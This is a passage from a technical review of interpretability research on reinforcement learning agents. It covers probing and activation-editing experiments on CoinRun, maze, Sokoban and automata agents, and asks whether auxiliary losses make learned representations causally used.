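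The text also describes the agent's situation without giving reasons for its actions, so it is not a rationale in the ordinary sense. The word "closer" is the nearest thing to a reason, since its label depends on whether the agent's own value estimate has risen. But a PPO agent uses value estimates for training, not for choosing actions. The subgoal line would be easier to test. If it names an object to pick up, researchers could count how often the agent goes to that object next, and compare this with how often a person who sees only the grid correctly guesses the agent's destination.

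## Evidence from interventions on trained agents

An agent can encode a quantity, and even predict it correctly, without using it to choose actions. Researchers can test for causal use by changing the encoded quantity inside the trained network while keeping the observation fixed, and checking whether the action changes. Some of the most detailed such experiments used agents that seem to have been trained without auxiliary losses, so they are a useful baseline.

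### How an edit tests causal use

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Find a direction $w$ in the activations that encodes the quantity, usually from the weights of a linear probe.
2. Work out what the agent should do if the quantity had a different value.
3. Replace the activations $z$ with $z' = z + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit, and let the rest of the network compute an action.
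4. Count how often the action changes as predicted.
5. Repeat the edit with a random direction of the same length.

The toy corridor agent, whose policy output was $2\ell$, where $\ell$ is the lamp unit, shows why the last step helps. Suppose its representation has 256 units and the policy uses only $\ell$. A push of length 2 along the lamp's direction changes $\ell$ from 1 to −1 and lowers the probability of going right from 0.88 to 0.12. A random push of the same length typically changes $\ell$ by only about $2/\sqrt{256} = 0.125$, so the probability barely changes. In a real network, a random push also disturbs other quantities that the policy uses, and the control measures how often these disturbances alone produce the predicted action.

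A random direction is a fairly weak control. An agent's activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so a push along any important direction may disrupt the policy more than a push along a random one. A stricter control is to edit a different quantity and check that the effects differ. An edit that fails to change the agent's behavior is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

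### Editing the remainder in Allchin's agents

Allchin made such edits in the networks trained on hidden automata, where the rules determine which action should follow. Suppose an agent in the mod 5 task is about to choose the final digit. If the remainder so far is 0, it should append 0, which keeps the number divisible by 5. If the remainder is 2, it should append 1, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Changing the encoded remainder from 0 to 2 should switch the agent's choice from 0 to 1. Changing it from 0 to 1 is not a useful test, because neither digit earns the reward when the remainder is 1.

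Allchin edited seven agents in which an auxiliary loss had led the network to encode the state. The edits produced the predicted action at rates of 0.32 to 0.68, compared with 0.00 to 0.21 for edits of the same size in random directions. This is good evidence that these agents at least partly used the encoded state.

In another task, the agent earns a reward if the sequence ends in 101. Allchin also edited agents that had learned this task from reward alone. The rates ranged from 0.04 to 0.47, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for edits in random directions. Although a probe could decode the state very accurately on this task, at least one agent responded to the edit no more than to a random one. That agent resembles the toy agent that encoded its position but did not use it.

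The two sets of rates don't show that auxiliary losses make agents use what they encode, because these experiments don't compare matched agents with and without an auxiliary loss. Allchin chose the seven agents because the auxiliary loss had worked, and does not say which tasks they had learned. In the 101 task, by contrast, agents tend to encode the state but play badly.

### Blinding a CoinRun agent to its hazards

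In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it must dodge hazards and reach a coin at the end of each level. They trained it with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The coin was the only reward, and they describe no auxiliary loss.

They began with the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Using integrated gradients, the method Lin and colleagues used to explain action values, they calculated how much each activation raised or lowered the value estimate. They then grouped the results into a few directions and labelled each direction after looking at the images that activated it most. Some directions responded to coins, some to buzzsaws, and some to enemies moving left.

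To test the labels, they removed a direction $v$ from the input to the next layer:

$$z' = z - \frac{v \cdot z}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Each direction was close to a single channel, so the edit was almost the same as switching that channel off. If the buzzsaw label was right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

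| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mostly caused the kind of failure expected from its label. Hilton and colleagues did not edit a random direction as a control, but the two edits serve as controls for each other, since general damage to the network would have made both kinds of failure more common. They report no measurable side effects, although failures caused by enemies moving right rose eightfold after the second edit, possibly because enemies can turn around.

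The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit therefore caused only about 39% of the additional failures that complete blindness would cause, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

### Diverse levels and readable features

CoinRun generates its levels at random. Hilton and colleagues found that they could interpret an agent's features only if it had trained on many levels. They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, according to which features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. For example, features that detect objects should usually be interpretable if the arrangement of objects varies enough. An agent that sees few levels can memorise them,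 for instance by learning when each one ends, so it has little need to learn what a buzzsaw looks like in general.

They tested this by training agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features per agent, checking whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The averages below combine their published results.

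| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is large, but the ratings are subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

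The features also became readable only at the level that CoinRun varies, the arrangement of objects. Earlier layers seemed to memorise small patterns of colour, and later ones mixed several objects in ways that were hard to decipher. The researchers had also reduced the convolutional layers from 12 to 5, which concentrated the object features in one layer and probably made them easier to read.

Any comparison of auxiliary losses therefore needs to keep the training levels and the architecture the same. The table also suggests that an auxiliary loss could indirectly make an agent's features easier to interpret by helping the agent generalise better to new levels, but this experiment does not test that.

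### Steering a maze agent through a few channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network was trained with PPO for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, and the paper mentions no auxiliary loss in the training. The cheese was always near the top-right corner during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

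A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, which is a form of feature alignment.

To test whether the 11 channels carry only the location of the cheese, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the channels' activations into its computation for the first. If the channels carry nothing else, the copy should matter only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. They measured the most likely action at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed that action in 40% of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels carry some other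 information as well. The same-place copy is a stricter control than a random direction, because both copies use activations that the network produces.

They also changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in channel 55 to 5.5. The agent then often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect over many targets, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path. If four steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the mean is 0.73, although the chance of taking all four is only 0.29.

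In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, the average was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake less than 3% of the time, so the edits gave only partial control. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

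Another experiment shows that adding and subtracting a meaningful direction need not have opposite effects. Mini and colleagues recorded the agent's activations in the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not change how often it did so.

### Finding and editing plans in a Sokoban agent

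Raiman and colleagues read forecasts from OpenAI Five, but these did not show whether the agent was following a plan or only encoding what was likely to happen. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the same problem by editing a trained agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

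The agent is a recurrent network whose three layers have the same 8 by 8 layout as the board. For each square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never". Its inputs were the 32 activations at that square, so it had only 160 weights. The probes did far better than equivalent probes trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed much of the answer.

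The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. In some puzzles, the arrows first showed a route that would not work, then changed to a longer one that would. This looks like planning, but it does not show that the agent acts on these routes.

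For that, they added a probe's weights $w_k$ for a chosen answer $k$ to the activations $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The probe's score for that answer is $w_k \cdot g$, so the edit raises it by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. The researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box by a short or a long route. The unedited agent took the short route. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route.

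| Edited route and layer | Success with probe directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, layer 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 |
| Agent's path, layer 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 |
| Agent's path, layer 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box's path, layer 1 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| Box's path, layer 2 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| Box's path, layer 3 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

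The ranges are standard deviations over five probes or five sets of random directions. Some random directions evidently worked quite often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, so a single random direction could have been a misleading control. The clearest result is for the box's path in layer 3, where the probe's directions succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones.

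Bush and colleagues also tracked the agent during the first 50 million steps of training. The plans became readable at about the time the agent began to solve more puzzles when given time to wait. This timing is weaker evidence than the edits, since many abilities improve together during training.

The Sokoban agent is less useful than the previous two as a baseline for auxiliary losses, because the label "model-free" does not establish that it trained without them. The label means that an agent has no explicit model of its environment to plan with, and this is also true of UNREAL, which trains with auxiliary losses.

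### Why saliency maps are not enough

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. People may use one to explain an agent's behavior, for instance by inferring that the agent turned because it saw a highlighted enemy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used these maps for reinforcement learning agents and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify.

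Atrey and colleagues proposed turning each explanation drawn from a saliency map into a counterfactual test, and applied this to three types of map on Atari games. For example, if a map highlights an enemy and someone infers that the agent is avoiding it, a researcher could move only the enemy and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

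Some attributions in the CoinRun experiments had the wrong sign, which is one reason to interpret attribution with caution. Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that correlations between features caused this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, but in the second case the wall would appear to lower the value estimate. They used attribution to find candidate features, but their evidence that the agent relied on those features came from the edits.

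### The missing comparison

The CoinRun and maze agents show that training on reward alone can produce features that people can name and that influence actions. So if researchers find a similar feature in an agent that also predicts depth or future states, they can credit the auxiliary loss only if the same agent trained without that loss lacks the feature or uses it less. But two agents in randomly generated games don't show that reward is usually enough to produce such features, and Allchin's agents often failed to encode the state when they learned from reward alone.

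None of these intervention experiments varies only the auxiliary loss and then measures whether the learned representations causally affect the agent's behavior. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues listed auxiliary predictive losses among the training changes that might make agents more interpretable, but left the question open.

Allchin's mod 5 agents would be good for testing whether a prediction loss that makes information easier to decode also makes it affect the agent's output more. When the extra channel was informative 10% of the time, agents with and without the loss earned almost the same reward, but the remainder was easier to decode from agents trained with it. Researchers could edit the representation of the remainder in both groups and compare how often the predicted digit changes to match. If the rates were equal, the loss would have made the remainder easier to decode without increasing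 its effect on the predicted digit.

The edits would have to be equally strong in both groups, for example by shifting the probe's output by the same margin, because an auxiliary loss can change the scale of the activations. The test would also need many training runs. The reward-only agents on the 101 task ranged from 0.04 to 0.47, so a difference between two groups of five could easily be due to chance.
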